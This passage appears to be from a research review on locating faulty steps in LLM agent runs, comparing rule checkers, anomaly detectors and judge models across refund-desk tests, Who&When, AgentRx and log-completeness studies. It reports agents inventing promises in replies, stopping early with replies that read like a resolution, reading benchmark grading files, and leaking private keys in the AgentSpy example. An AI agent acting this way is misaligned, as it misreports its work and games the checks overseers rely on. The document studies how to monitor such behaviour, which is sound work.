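Three June 2026 bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tried other ways of dividing runs into countable items. Their results were weak or mixed. All three used a judge model to decide which answers were right, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with a judge.

Nguyen (2026), in *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, ranked roles instead of actions. The study used HyperAgent, a coding system with a planner, a navigator, an editor and an executor. All but the planner have assistants. Nearly every role takes part in every run, so counting which runs contain a role produces ties. Nguyen therefore weighted the roles by how many messages they sent or by how many of their messages resembled the final code. The second version, which used a language model to compare the texts, put the right role first for three of five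 coding tasks, with 20 runs per task, but never found the right top three.

The weights didn't fully resolve the ties. On one task with 11 failed and 9 passed runs, the four highest Ochiai scores based on message counts were between 0.72 and 0.74. A role that was fully active in every run would also score 0.74 (11 ÷ √(11 × 20)), so the top of that ranking mostly reflects which roles were highly active in every run.

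*Can Timing Localize Agent Failures?* (Schouwenaars, 2026) added the time at which an action occurs. A language model first sorted HyperAgent's messages into types such as "instruction" and "report". The most successful version then divided each run into 39 equal parts and counted an instruction from the planner in the first part separately from one in the last. Its top-ranked item recovered 27.8% of the faulty combinations of role and action on average, compared with 1.4% without the time divisions. The highest possible average was 31.9%, because one item can't cover several faults.

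That is a large improvement, but Schouwenaars chose the number of parts using the same three tasks that produced the result. Three other ways of dividing the time did little or no better than not dividing it. The successful version worked because the planner tended to go wrong at the very start, with a bad plan, or at the very end, by declaring the task finished too early. Faulty edits, which could happen at many points in a run, were harder to separate from good ones.

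*Interaction Pattern-Based Fault Localization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Duminică, 2026) describes a method that needs no language model to prepare the data. An ordinary parser converts each log into a sequence of actions, each labelled with one of eight types, such as "plan", "act" or "error". Ochiai is then used to rank short sequences of these actions. A judge model examined failed runs of MetaGPT, a system for writing software, that contained the top-ranked four-action sequence. It decided that the sequence contained the start of the failure in 68.4% of these runs, compared with 15.3% for randomly chosen sequences.

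This is the most encouraging of the three results, but eight action types can't describe every fault. At the refund desk, an eligibility check and a refund would both count as "act", so skipping the check would only make a sequence of identical actions slightly shorter.

### Comparing a run with successful ones

A program can learn what successful runs look like and search a failed run for departures from them. Duminică does this with a Markov model, which uses passed runs to estimate how likely each action is to follow the ones before it. Suppose that after reading the refund policy, successful agents check eligibility 95% of the time and issue a refund immediately 5% of the time. The "surprise" of an action is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.05 for the check and 3.0 for the immediate refund. The immediate refund would stand out even though nobody had written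 a rule about it. However, for every system tested in Duminică's experiments, the Markov model selected the same top three sequences as the spectrum-based ranking, which counts actions in both passed and failed runs.

*Error Trace Regression* also uses each step's position in the run. The method gives each step an anomaly score based on how far the step departs from a reference distribution of healthy runs. It then uses this score and the step number to estimate the probability that the run will fail. The aim is to find an early mistake, such as a planning error at step 3 that spoils the next fifty steps before anyone can see a failure.

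On three benchmarks (ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop), the method identified 81% of the root-cause steps (a sensitivity of 0.81). Evaluating only the final outcome identified 23%, and baselines that used log-probabilities, a measure of the probability a language model assigns to a piece of text, reached 47%. The method also reduced the median distance from the right step by 4.1 steps.

The 0.47 is the more useful comparison, since a verdict on the outcome doesn't contain a step number. Sensitivity also doesn't count false alarms, so a program that flagged every step would score 1.0. The abstract omits the false-alarm rate, how the researchers established the true root causes, and whether a language model helps produce the anomaly scores. The paper includes a proof that the estimator is consistent, meaning its estimates approach the true values of the statistical model as the data grow. The proof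 doesn't show whether a step with a high score caused the failure.

More detail is available for OAT, a detector trained only on successful runs by Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*. A language model reads each step, and the program takes the numbers that the model computes internally as a description of that step. The model gives no opinion on whether the step is right. A small neural network then learns how these descriptions change over the course of a successful run. If h(t) is the actual description of step t and ĥ(t) is the one the network expects, the anomaly score is

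e(t) = ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖²,

the squared distance between them.

Yeh and colleagues set the reporting threshold so that 20% of the steps in held-out successful runs score above it. Their successful runs averaged about seven steps, so the detector would wrongly flag one or two steps in a typical successful run. The detector is meant only for runs already known to have failed.

The researchers had 103 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. They tested the detector on 88 failed MCP-Atlas runs, whose faulty steps they had labelled themselves, and on Who&When without retraining it. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged steps that are faulty with the share of faulty steps that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

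| Method | MCP-Atlas | Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.212 | 0.151 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector | 0.411 | not tested |
| OAT, flagging steps above the threshold | 0.435 | 0.211 |
| OAT, flagging the three highest scores | 0.420 | 0.225 |

Yeh and colleagues report gains of 20 and 7 percentage points over the judge models. On MCP-Atlas, though, both judges did worse than random choice, so beating them there means little. The isolation forest, which scores each step separately without using their order, came within 0.024 of OAT. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the descriptions of the steps rather than from modelling how a run develops.

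OAT's reported speed advantage over the judge models depends on whether the descriptions already exist. If they do, as they can when a company runs its own model and saves the numbers, OAT is 200 to 5,000 times faster. If another model has to read the run first, a diagnosis takes about a second on two high-end graphics processors, and OAT is only 4 to 35 times faster.

### Symptoms that look worse than the cause

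An error early in a run can cause failed calls, retries and contradictions that may look more unusual than the error itself. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this "downstream contamination". In one of their examples from Who&When, a wrong click at step 12 opens an irrelevant page, and the system spends the following steps trying to recover.

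Counting has the same difficulty. If an error message and a retry always follow a bad search, and never occur otherwise, all three appear in the same runs and get the same Ochiai score.

OAT also doesn't seem to separate the two reliably. Its highest-scoring step in a Who&When run was as likely to fall before the labelled step as after it. The earliest step it flagged fell before the labelled one in 68% of runs, a figure that may include exact matches. Yeh and colleagues take this as evidence that OAT finds the start of an error more often than its consequences. But a flag before the labelled step can also be a false alarm, and false alarms are likely because a fifth of normal steps exceed the threshold. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual step need not be a cause and that a cause need not look unusual.

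Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues try to trace the symptoms back. Their method, SOAP, learns from failed runs in which nobody has labelled the faulty step. As with OAT, a language model supplies a numerical description of each step. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the program can find common patterns in the descriptions and give a high score S(i) to any step i that fits a chosen group of them poorly. It then calculates

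adjusted score = S(i) + γ × B(i),

where B(i) is a weighted average of the scores of all later steps and γ sets how much they count. The weights come from the language model's attention, which measures how much the model draws on step i when it reads a later step. An inconspicuous step can therefore rise to the top if many suspicious steps depend on it.

On the generated systems in Who&When, the adjustment raised SOAP's rate of finding the exact step from 39.2% to 47.6% of runs. On the hand-built system, the rate was 33.3% before the adjustment and 34.5% after it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues retested OAT with a smaller language model than the original study used, and it found the exact step in 16.7% of runs on the generated systems and 10.1% on the hand-built one.

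SOAP does use some step labels, however. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs, a fifth of each dataset, to choose γ and the group of patterns. Using all the patterns instead of the chosen group lowered accuracy on the generated systems from 39.2% to 12.2%, before any adjustment for later steps. A company with no labels might not get the published results.

Separating causes from symptoms is also hard in ordinary software, where researchers have worked on it for more than 20 years. Smytzek and Zeller examined 310 real bugs in Python programs. In 15.3% of cases, standard formulas gave the top rank to a line that the developers later fixed. Adding information about variable values and data flow raised this only to 16.1%, and random weights did slightly better, at 17.3%. Only one test failed for 72% of the bugs, and many features distinguish a single failing test from the passing ones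 equally well. Training on known faults from other projects raised accuracy to 29.0%, but that again requires labels.

### Rules inferred from the agent's own behaviour

A program could also try to reconstruct a missing specification from the run. *Specification-Based Fault Localization for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Aksoy, 2026), another Delft bachelor thesis, does this with a language model. GPT-4o first writes rules from the agents' instructions and tool descriptions, if the trace contains them. After each step, it writes up to five more based on what has happened so far, and the system also checks these at every later step. Ordinary code checks the rules it can express, and a smaller language model checks the rest. GPT-4o then diagnoses the fault from the violations and the trace, so the method still relies on a language model for the verdict.

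On 18 runs labelled by people, the system identified the right type of failure in 6, compared with 1 when the judge had no rules. It also identifies a step, but the dataset doesn't record which steps were at fault, so these results don't show whether the rules help locate the faulty step.

Another test used 14 failed HyperAgent runs whose logs contained no instructions or tool descriptions. For 13 of them, the system produced no general rules, and all 513 violations came from rules that it wrote during the run. Such rules can miss a step that the agent skipped. If a refund agent never checks eligibility, nothing in its trace suggests that it should. A language model might guess that refunds need a check, but it could just as easily guess a requirement that the company doesn't have.

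A program that learns from many runs can mistake a common fault for normal behavior. In Mohammadi's experiment with a real agent, most of the correct escalations skipped the eligibility check. If the company requires that check, a program that learned from those runs would treat skipping it as the usual procedure and the compliant runs as exceptions. Selecting only successful runs doesn't help, because runs with silent faults pass an outcome check and a detector like OAT would still learn from them.

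Comparing failed runs with passed ones also fails to reveal a violation common to both. If an agent skips the eligibility check in 6 of 10 failed runs and 6 of 10 passed ones, "no eligibility check" scores 0.55, the same as any harmless habit that occurs at the same rates.

Comparing failed and passed runs can even point to a correct step. Suppose the agent always skips the check and refunds the full price, and 10 of its 20 orders carry a restocking fee. Those 10 runs fail and the others pass. If the agent reads about the fee in the refund policy, "policy mentions a fee" appears in every failed run and no passed one, so it gets a perfect score of 1. The missing check gets only 0.71 because the agent also skips it in the passed runs. Repeating a single task, as FAMAS does, removes the differences between orders. But if that task's order carries a fee, every repeat fails, leaving no passed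 runs for comparison.

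## How do rule checkers compare with judge models at finding the step?

A fair comparison needs runs in which the faulty step is known for certain. Mohammadi created such runs at the refund desk. A script produced correct runs, and a program turned some of them into 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of the six fault types described earlier. The program changed one part of each run and replayed the calls on a fresh copy of the desk, so the desk itself produced every result. The test set also contains 100 correct runs.

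The eight-rule checker located 66.7% of the faults exactly, and a 14-billion-parameter judge model located 72.3%. Neither raised a false alarm on the 100 correct runs. The two methods had similar totals but missed different faults.

### Five evaluators, 400 runs

The other evaluators in the test were all judge models. Each received the written procedure and a list of the six fault types, and had to write out its reasoning before its verdict.

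- The reply-only judge, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, saw just the request and the final reply.
- The step judge was the same model, but it saw the whole trace and had to check each step in order and name the first one that went wrong.
- The small step judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had the same prompt as the step judge.
- The voting judge ran the step judge three times with some randomness and took the majority verdict.

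Some counts in the table are derived from the published percentages.

| Evaluator | Faults detected, of 300 | Faults located exactly, of 300 | False alarms, of 100 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 200 | 200 (66.7%) | 0 | 0.0 |
| Reply-only judge | 184 | not asked | 33 | 3.5 |
| Step judge | 257 | 217 (72.3%) | 0 | 10.4 |
| Small step judge | 297 | 222 (74.0%) | 100 | 1.5 |
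| Voting judge | 253 | 224 (74.7%) | 1 | 30.2 |

On its own, the share of faults located is a poor way to rank these evaluators. The small step judge beats both the rule checker and the larger step judge on that measure, although it called 397 of the 400 runs faulty, including every correct one. It also has a higher F1 score for detection than the rule checker (0.85 against 0.80), because three-quarters of the test runs are faulty and flagging every run in such a set gives a high F1 score. It gave only 15 different explanations across its 400 verdicts.

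Still, the small judge named the right step in 222 faulty runs, so its step numbers were somewhat informative even though its verdicts were not. It might be useful for runs already known to be faulty. Its inability to recognise a correct run would not show up in tests on a dataset of only failed runs, such as Who&When.

### Detection that was not detection

A detection rate can mislead even when an evaluator doesn't flag everything. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge reads the same text for those faults as for the correct run. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type.

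Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

An evaluator that flags every faulty run and no correct run scores +1, and one that flags faulty and correct runs equally often scores 0. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge scored exactly 0. In all 151 pairs for which the test set contains the correct original, it gave both runs the same verdict, confidence and explanation.

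The judge's detection rates range from 34% to 76% because it flagged refunds much more often than escalations, even when the replies were correct. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds and 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 correct escalations for expired orders, non-refundable items and orders belonging to someone else. Skipped eligibility checks and unauthorised amounts can occur only where a refund is due, so the judge appeared to detect about three-quarters of them. The rate was 34% for repeated lookups and invented item codes, which occur in every kind of case.

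Sorting the faults into loud and silent ones doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge's paired discrimination was only +0.39 for loud faults and +0.05 for silent ones, and all of it came from the two fault types that change the reply. Its flag rates alone, 84% for loud faults and 45% for silent ones, would suggest that it is fairly good at noticing bad outcomes.

Across all pairs, the step judge scored +0.83, the rule checker +0.60, the reply-only judge +0.16 and the small step judge −0.01. A set with more faults that the rules cover would favour the rule checker, so the order of the top two depends on the mix of faults.

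### Where the rules and the step judge disagree

The table shows how many of the 50 faults of each type the two methods caught. The rule checker identified the right step every time it detected a fault, so it has only one column.

| Inserted fault | Rules: detected and located | Step judge: detected | Step judge: located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0 | 50 | 50 |
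| Requests the policy for an invented item | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | 50 | 48 | 8 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 200 | 257 | 217 |

The step judge located 17 more faults than the rule checker. It found 59 faults for which the checker has no rule, but missed 42 early stops that the checker found. Mohammadi chose to include 50 faults of each type, so this lead is weak evidence of which method would do better elsewhere. Without the repeated lookups, the rule checker would have located more faults, 200 to 167.

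Most of the judge's failures to locate early stops came from the out-of-range step numbers described earlier. The labels place an early stop at the last executed step, and the rule checker follows the same convention, so its answers were bound to match. Mohammadi reran the step judge in October 2026 and kept the out-of-range numbers. The judge detected 44 early stops and placed 6 at the last executed step and 18 at the position of the missing action, which is equally sensible. The other 20 answers fit neither convention. If every out-of-range number in the original experiment had been acceptable, the judge would have located 83.7% of all faults, but the rerun suggests that many were wrong.

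The invented promises are a more serious failure, because the judge had the evidence and was explicitly told to accept only supported statements in the reply. The program had added one of four sentences to each of these replies. The judge flagged an apology that mentioned a EUR 10 voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs combined. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that no tool result mentioned. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Of its 41 explanations for missed promises, 39 discussed the reply and 11 mentioned the invented content without flagging it.

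Asking the judge three times and taking a vote didn't help. It still missed 42 of the promises, and in 32 of those runs the judge found nothing wrong in any of its three attempts. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but most of these errors were the same each time.

The step judge was also less reliable than the rule checker at naming the type of fault, which someone needs to know to assign the fault to a layer. It chose the wrong type for 74 of the 257 faults it detected. For example, it classed 35 of the 50 invented item codes as using the wrong tool. That is partly a problem with the categories, since requesting a policy for an item that doesn't exist could count as either. The rule checker assigned the right type to every fault it detected, because each rule has a fixed label.

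### What the judge is told, and what runs it

A judge's accuracy depends on its instructions as well as on what it sees. In the October experiment, Mohammadi also showed the model the whole trace but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It still caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but it missed 44 of the 50 repeated lookups and 18 of the 50 invented item codes. When told to check each step, it caught all of them.

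A judge's verdicts can change even when the model and prompt stay the same. Between August and October, Mohammadi updated the software that runs the model. The reply-only judge then gave a different verdict on 111 of the 400 runs, with randomness switched off both times. The step judge changed only 8 verdicts, although its answer about the step changed in 24 runs. A team using a judge to compare fault rates between months would have to rule out such shifts first, whereas a rule checker returns the same verdicts until someone edits the rules.

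The rule checker also uses no tokens, the units of text that language models process and providers usually charge for. The step judge used about 1,400 per run. The step judge took 10.4 seconds per run on one workstation, so it would need about 29 hours for 10,000 runs, and the voting judge would need about 84. These figures exclude the time needed to write and test the rules.

Neither method's results on the correct runs prove that it is safe to use as an automatic gate. The rule checker was certain to raise no false alarms, because the script that produced those runs obeys all eight rules. The step judge raised none in 100 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6% (the top of the 95% confidence interval). If 50 of every 1,000 runs were faulty, the judge would catch about 43 of them, but at a false-alarm rate of 3.6% it would also flag about 34 correct runs, so nearly half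 of its reports would be wrong.

### Runs by a real agent

When Qwen2.5 itself ran the desk 60 times, all 13 of its known faulty runs were early stops, a narrower range of mistakes than the program had inserted. It stopped early in all ten cases where the order had already been refunded and in three where the order belonged to someone else.

| Evaluator | Flagged, of 13 faulty runs | Flagged, of 47 runs that passed |
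|---|---|---|
| Reply-only judge | 11 | 18 |
| Step judge | 6 | 4 |

The step judge did much worse here than on the inserted early stops, where it caught 44 of 50 in the same October session. In the inserted stops, the agent ends with a message that it is still looking into the request. In the seven real runs that the judge missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that read like a resolution. The reply-only judge caught more of the faulty runs, but it also flagged 38% of the others.

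The rule checker's accuracy can't be measured on these runs, because its verdicts helped supply the labels. The step judge's flags on the four passing runs may not be false alarms, because each run contains a repeated call, which the eight rules ignore. The same model acted as both agent and judge, so a different judge might have found more faults.

The small number of real runs is one of several reasons not to generalise from this study. It covers a single desk, two small models from 2024 and one fault per run, whereas a real agent's mistakes often lead to others. Both methods also had unusually good information about what to look for. Four of the fault types match rules in the checker, and the judge's prompt gave examples of several faults almost exactly as the program inserted them, including "looking the order up a second time when it needed the item's refund policy". A judge that had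 to recognise an unfamiliar fault would probably do worse.

### Judge accuracy on Who&When since 2025

Most published figures for judge models come from Who&When, where the task is much harder. Its runs have up to 130 steps, there is no written procedure to check them against, and the label is the decisive step. Researchers report step accuracy, the share of runs in which the method names the labelled step, and agent accuracy, the share in which it names the right agent in a team of several. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is strictly coarser, because one agent can act many times in a run.

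In 2025 tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best agent accuracy was 53.5% and the best step accuracy was 14.2%. A judge that read the whole log at once was best at naming the agent, while one that read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake was best at naming the step. The 14.2% is an average of four results, for two groups of runs, each with and without the task's correct answer. The table lists these results separately and adds two later methods.

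| Method | Step accuracy, generated systems | Step accuracy, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, given the correct answer | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the answer | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| CHIEF | 37.3% | 17.0% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the judge search for the faulty step. The system first writes down how the task should go, using the request, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final output, but none of the steps in between. This keeps the agent's flawed reasoning from shaping the expectation. It then marks suspicious steps and labels how each pair is related, for example whether the later step builds on the earlier one, corrects it or ignores it. The system discards steps whose effects never reach the final output, keeps up to three candidates, and assesses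 whether correcting each one would have produced the right result. The two FALAT figures are the best for each group of runs, and CHIEF's two figures come from different underlying models, so each column is a separate comparison.

Liao and colleagues model how errors spread through a run, and their method had the best step accuracy in their comparison on both groups of runs. Step accuracy was still markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) have several evaluators review a judge's first answer and vote, weighting each vote by the evaluator's stated confidence. They found that neither the first answer nor the vote was accurate enough to use directly. Their system, AgentLocate, instead uses the reviews to train the judge further, and they report that the trained judge beats earlier methods on Who&When and a second benchmark.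 Their weak result for voting agrees with Mohammadi's.

FALAT's accuracy is close to that of SOAP, the statistical method from the previous section, which reached 47.6% and 34.5% using some labelled runs but no judge model.

These percentages can't be compared with the step judge's 72.3% at the refund desk, where a correct run has six steps and the judge knows the procedure. The labels also differ in quality. *AgentRx* relabelled 44 of the runs from Who&When's hand-built system, marking the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover, and chose the same step as the original annotators in only 16. A method that matched one set of labels perfectly would score 36% on the other. Some of the errors that methods make on these runs may be disagreements about what the fault is.

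### Rules first, then a judge

*AgentRx* combines rule checks with a judge model. GPT-5 writes the rules from the tool descriptions, the written policy if there is one, and the trace. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. An ordinary program runs some of the tests, and a language model runs those that require interpretation. The system logs every violation with its step number and the evidence. The judge then reads the log and the trace and picks the critical step. It may disregard violations as irrelevant or mistaken.

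The judge makes the final decision because a list of violations doesn't show which one caused the failure. In one run from τ-bench's online shop, the agent broke the policy at step 3 by giving out product information before it had verified the customer's identity. It verified the customer later. At step 7, it miscounted the T-shirts in a tool result, and the wrong number made the task fail. A program can catch the miscount by counting the available shirts in the same result. Step 7 is the critical step, even though the first violation was at step 3.

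The benchmark contains 115 failed runs, which took people almost 43 hours to label. The runs come from τ-bench's shop, Flash (a Microsoft system that diagnoses incidents in cloud services) and Magentic-One (the hand-built system in Who&When). The table shows how often the judge picked the labelled step, averaged over three attempts.

| Runs | Number | Judge alone | Judge with violation log | Best version |
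|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 29 | 32.2% | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Flash | 42 | 80.9% | 81.8% | 83.3% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 31.8% | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Magentic-One, up to 50 steps | 27 | 42.0% | 45.7% | 46.9% |

The log made a large difference only on τ-bench, the one source with a written policy. The best version for Flash used only a checklist of failure types, without the log. On the full set of Magentic-One runs, the log made the judge worse. Magentic-One runs average 6.7 failures each, compared with 1.3 for τ-bench, so a list of violations narrows the search much less. *AgentRx* acknowledges that false or secondary violations can mislead the judge.

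Part of the improvement on τ-bench also came from language models. In a version that wrote new rules after each step, violations found by ordinary programs raised accuracy from 32.2% to 36.8%, and adding those found by a model raised it to 41.4%. With 29 runs, each gain is little more than one run. In a separate test of rule sources, rules written from the policy and tool descriptions alone gave 41.4%, rules written from the trace gave 43.7%, and both together gave 48.3%. A model that writes a rule after reading the trace has already started to judge the run, so the result from the policy and tool descriptions alone is the closest to what a fixed set of rules could contribute.

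A judge makes the final choice in all of these comparisons, so they don't measure how often the first violation in the log would have been the right answer by itself.

### Dividing the work

Taken together, these experiments suggest a division by type of fault:

| Fault | Better suited to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check, ungrounded value, unauthorised amount | rules | exact location at almost no cost |
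| Missing final action | rules | the convention for the step number is fixed in advance |
| Misread tool result | rules if a program can recompute the value, otherwise a judge | the T-shirt count needs no interpretation, but a misread web page does |
| Valid call that serves no purpose | a judge | a strict rule about the sequence also rejects acceptable routes |
| Bad plan or wrong diagnosis | a judge, with modest accuracy | there is seldom a rule to break |
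| Invented promise in the reply | neither method as tested | the rules ignored the reply, and the judge rarely checked it |
| Several violations in one failed run | rules, then a judge | the rules list the candidates, and the judge weighs their effects |

At the refund desk, the simplest combination would be to accept the rule checker's answer whenever it reports a violation and send every other run to the step judge. Mohammadi didn't test this, but the result can be calculated from the published counts. The rules would locate 200 faults and the judge another 59, or 259 out of 300 (86.3%), with no false alarms on the 100 correct runs. The 41 faults not located would all be invented promises.

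The combination would also halve the number of runs the judge has to read, but only because half of the test runs break one of the eight rules. At a desk where 95% of runs are correct, the judge would still read almost all of them. The reduction is greater when a team examines only failed runs.

The order of the two methods also affects which one determines the final result. It makes sense to let the judge model dismiss a harmless violation, such as the late identity check, when the goal is to explain why a run failed. But if the goal is to check whether the agent followed the procedure, the rule checker's result should be final, because the judge could dismiss a real violation.

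## When does the record of a run not contain the answer?

In Mohammadi's test, every inserted fault changed the full trace, so the rule checker missed faults only where it lacked a rule. Everyday logs often contain much less. If the missing part is needed to tell one fault from another, neither a better rule nor a better judge model can find the faulty step.

### Two runs with the same record

Suppose the refund desk's log records only the name of each tool called and whether the call succeeded. The two runs below are for order A, which cost EUR 200 and has an authorised refund of EUR 180.

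| Step | In the log | What happened in run 1 | What happened in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `get_customer`, succeeded | right customer | right customer |
| 1 | `lookup_order`, succeeded | order A | order A |
| 2 | `get_policy`, succeeded | right item | right item |
| 3 | `check_eligibility`, succeeded | order B, EUR 120 authorised | order A, EUR 180 authorised |
| 4 | `issue_refund`, succeeded | order A, EUR 120 | order A, EUR 200 |
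| 5 | `reply`, succeeded | sent | sent |

The first violating step is step 3 in run 1, where the agent checks an order it never looked up, and step 4 in run 2, where it refunds too much. Both runs leave the same record, so a deterministic method that reads only the record must give the same answer for both. Step 3 is wrong for run 2, step 4 is wrong for run 1, and any other step is wrong for both. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the probabilities of answering step 3 and step 4 add up to at most 1, so the average accuracy on the pair can't exceed 50%. A correct run would also leave this record, so the record isn't enough to determine whether there was a fault.

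In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for pairs of runs in which one follows a rule and the other breaks it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calls a fault "view-blind" if it leaves the judge's input unchanged, as four of Mohammadi's fault types did for the judge that saw only the reply.

How much a log must contain depends on the rule being checked. Tool names alone would be enough to detect a skipped eligibility check. Detecting the fault in run 1 would also require the arguments, which would show order B at step 3. Detecting the fault in run 2 would require the result of the check as well, because EUR 200 would be the right refund if there were no restocking fee.

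### Pairs built to look alike

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested how language models handle such pairs. In its simulated workflows, an agent has to update one record, such as a ticket or an order. One component selects a short reference to that record, and later components use it. To create a fault, a program substitutes a valid reference to a different record. Nothing looks wrong until a later step resolves the reference. The workflow then updates the wrong record, and a final check reports the mismatch. The benchmark has 96 correct runs and 108 pairs of faulty runs. The two runs in each pair differ only in where the bad reference entered.

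With the full record, all five models detected faults almost perfectly, and four of them found the faulty step in 85% to 97% of the faulty runs. The fifth, Qwen 3.7 Max, found it in 34%. Zhu and Pu then reduced the record to formats with only generic fields from two common logging standards. Detection stayed almost perfect (F1 of at least 0.995), but no model found the faulty step more than 0.5% of the time. The models nearly always named the update to the wrong record, which was only a symptom of the fault.

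They also removed one kind of information at a time, using 144 of the faulty runs:

| Removed from the record | Faulty step found (range over five models) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 40–100% |
| the selected reference | 0% |
| the registry that links references to records | 9–66% |
| links between steps | 56–100% |
| tool inputs and state changes | 81–100% |
| expected and actual values in the final check | 40–99% |
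| error status | 41–100% |

Without the selected reference, the two records in every pair are identical, so no method could exceed 50%. The models scored 0% because they nearly always chose the step that resolved the reference, which was never the faulty one. Removing tool inputs and state changes didn't lower the scores of four models, possibly because these details had steered them toward later steps. Zhu and Pu didn't test a rule checker. Such a checker could require every selected reference to lead to the record named in the task, but it would need both the reference and the registry.

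The models could also answer that the evidence was insufficient, which is the only justified answer when two records are identical. No model named a step when very little information remained, but the results varied widely when the records were detailed and still identical. The table also shows the effect of telling the models to rule out other explanations before answering.

| Model | Named a step without enough evidence | After the instruction | Abstained needlessly | After the instruction |
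|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When a judge model gives a step number, that does not show that the record identifies the faulty step. The main benchmark covers only one kind of fault, an artificial one. In a small test of 25 faults of a second kind, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92% to 0% when the record omitted the faulty decision.

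### Fuller and thinner records of real failures

Chen and colleagues used TraceElephant's 220 failed runs to measure how missing information affects locating faults. Their full records include the inputs to each step (the exact prompt and messages a component received) and metadata such as the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design. A language model looked for the fault in each run, and it could browse the record and see the task's correct answer.

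| Record | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The last row corresponds to logs like those in Who&When, which contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues report that full records improve step accuracy by 76% in relative terms, or 13 percentage points. They also estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the outputs alone.

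Missing information explains only part of the low accuracy, because the model still chose the wrong step in 70% of runs when it had all the information. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. With full records of Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% for faults in the first third of the run and 52% for faults in the last third.

### What commonly goes missing

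| Missing from the record | A rule that becomes undecidable |
|---|---|
| Tool results | The refund must equal the authorised amount |
| Inputs passed between agents | An agent told that an approval no longer holds must cancel the order |
| The order of parallel calls | The eligibility result must arrive before the refund starts |
| Actions outside the logged tools | Customer data must never go to an outside server |
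| Any log independent of the agent | The agent must run the tests before reporting that they pass |

Content can be missing by default. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the model's input messages, output messages and system instructions "Opt-In" and warns that they may contain sensitive information. In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, the sample record of a tool's execution has the tool's name, type and call ID, but no arguments or result. A company that logs only these fields would have a record much like the one in the refund example. The arguments do appear in the model's output messages, if the company records those.

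When one agent hands work to another, the log may show that the first wrote a correction to shared memory but not that the second received it. Yu and colleagues studied 398 pairs of runs in which one run complied with a duty and the other violated it. They removed evidence such as receipt of a message, permission to act, or whether a repair was still in place at the deadline. This made the two runs identical in 328 pairs (82%), and restoring the evidence made them distinguishable again in 321 of those. The researchers chose what to remove, so 82% is not an estimate for ordinary logs. In a separate set of 360 recorded runs, annotators could not decide whether 29 (8%) contained a violation.

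If the log stores only the turn in which the agent requested parallel calls, it doesn't show the order in which they ran. For example, a refund could have run before or after an eligibility check requested in the same turn. Start and end times for each call would show the order, as long as the clocks are accurate enough.

A trace can also miss what happens inside a single step. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them. The trace shows one command, but not the files or server involved. AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated environment and records which programs the agent and its scripts start, which files they open and which servers they contact. The researchers ran 77 tasks three times each. Among tasks in which all three runs passed the tests, they found that the agent read the benchmark's grading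 files in 7% of cases and did things unrelated to the task in 18%. This kind of log still doesn't cover what a remote service does after the agent contacts it.

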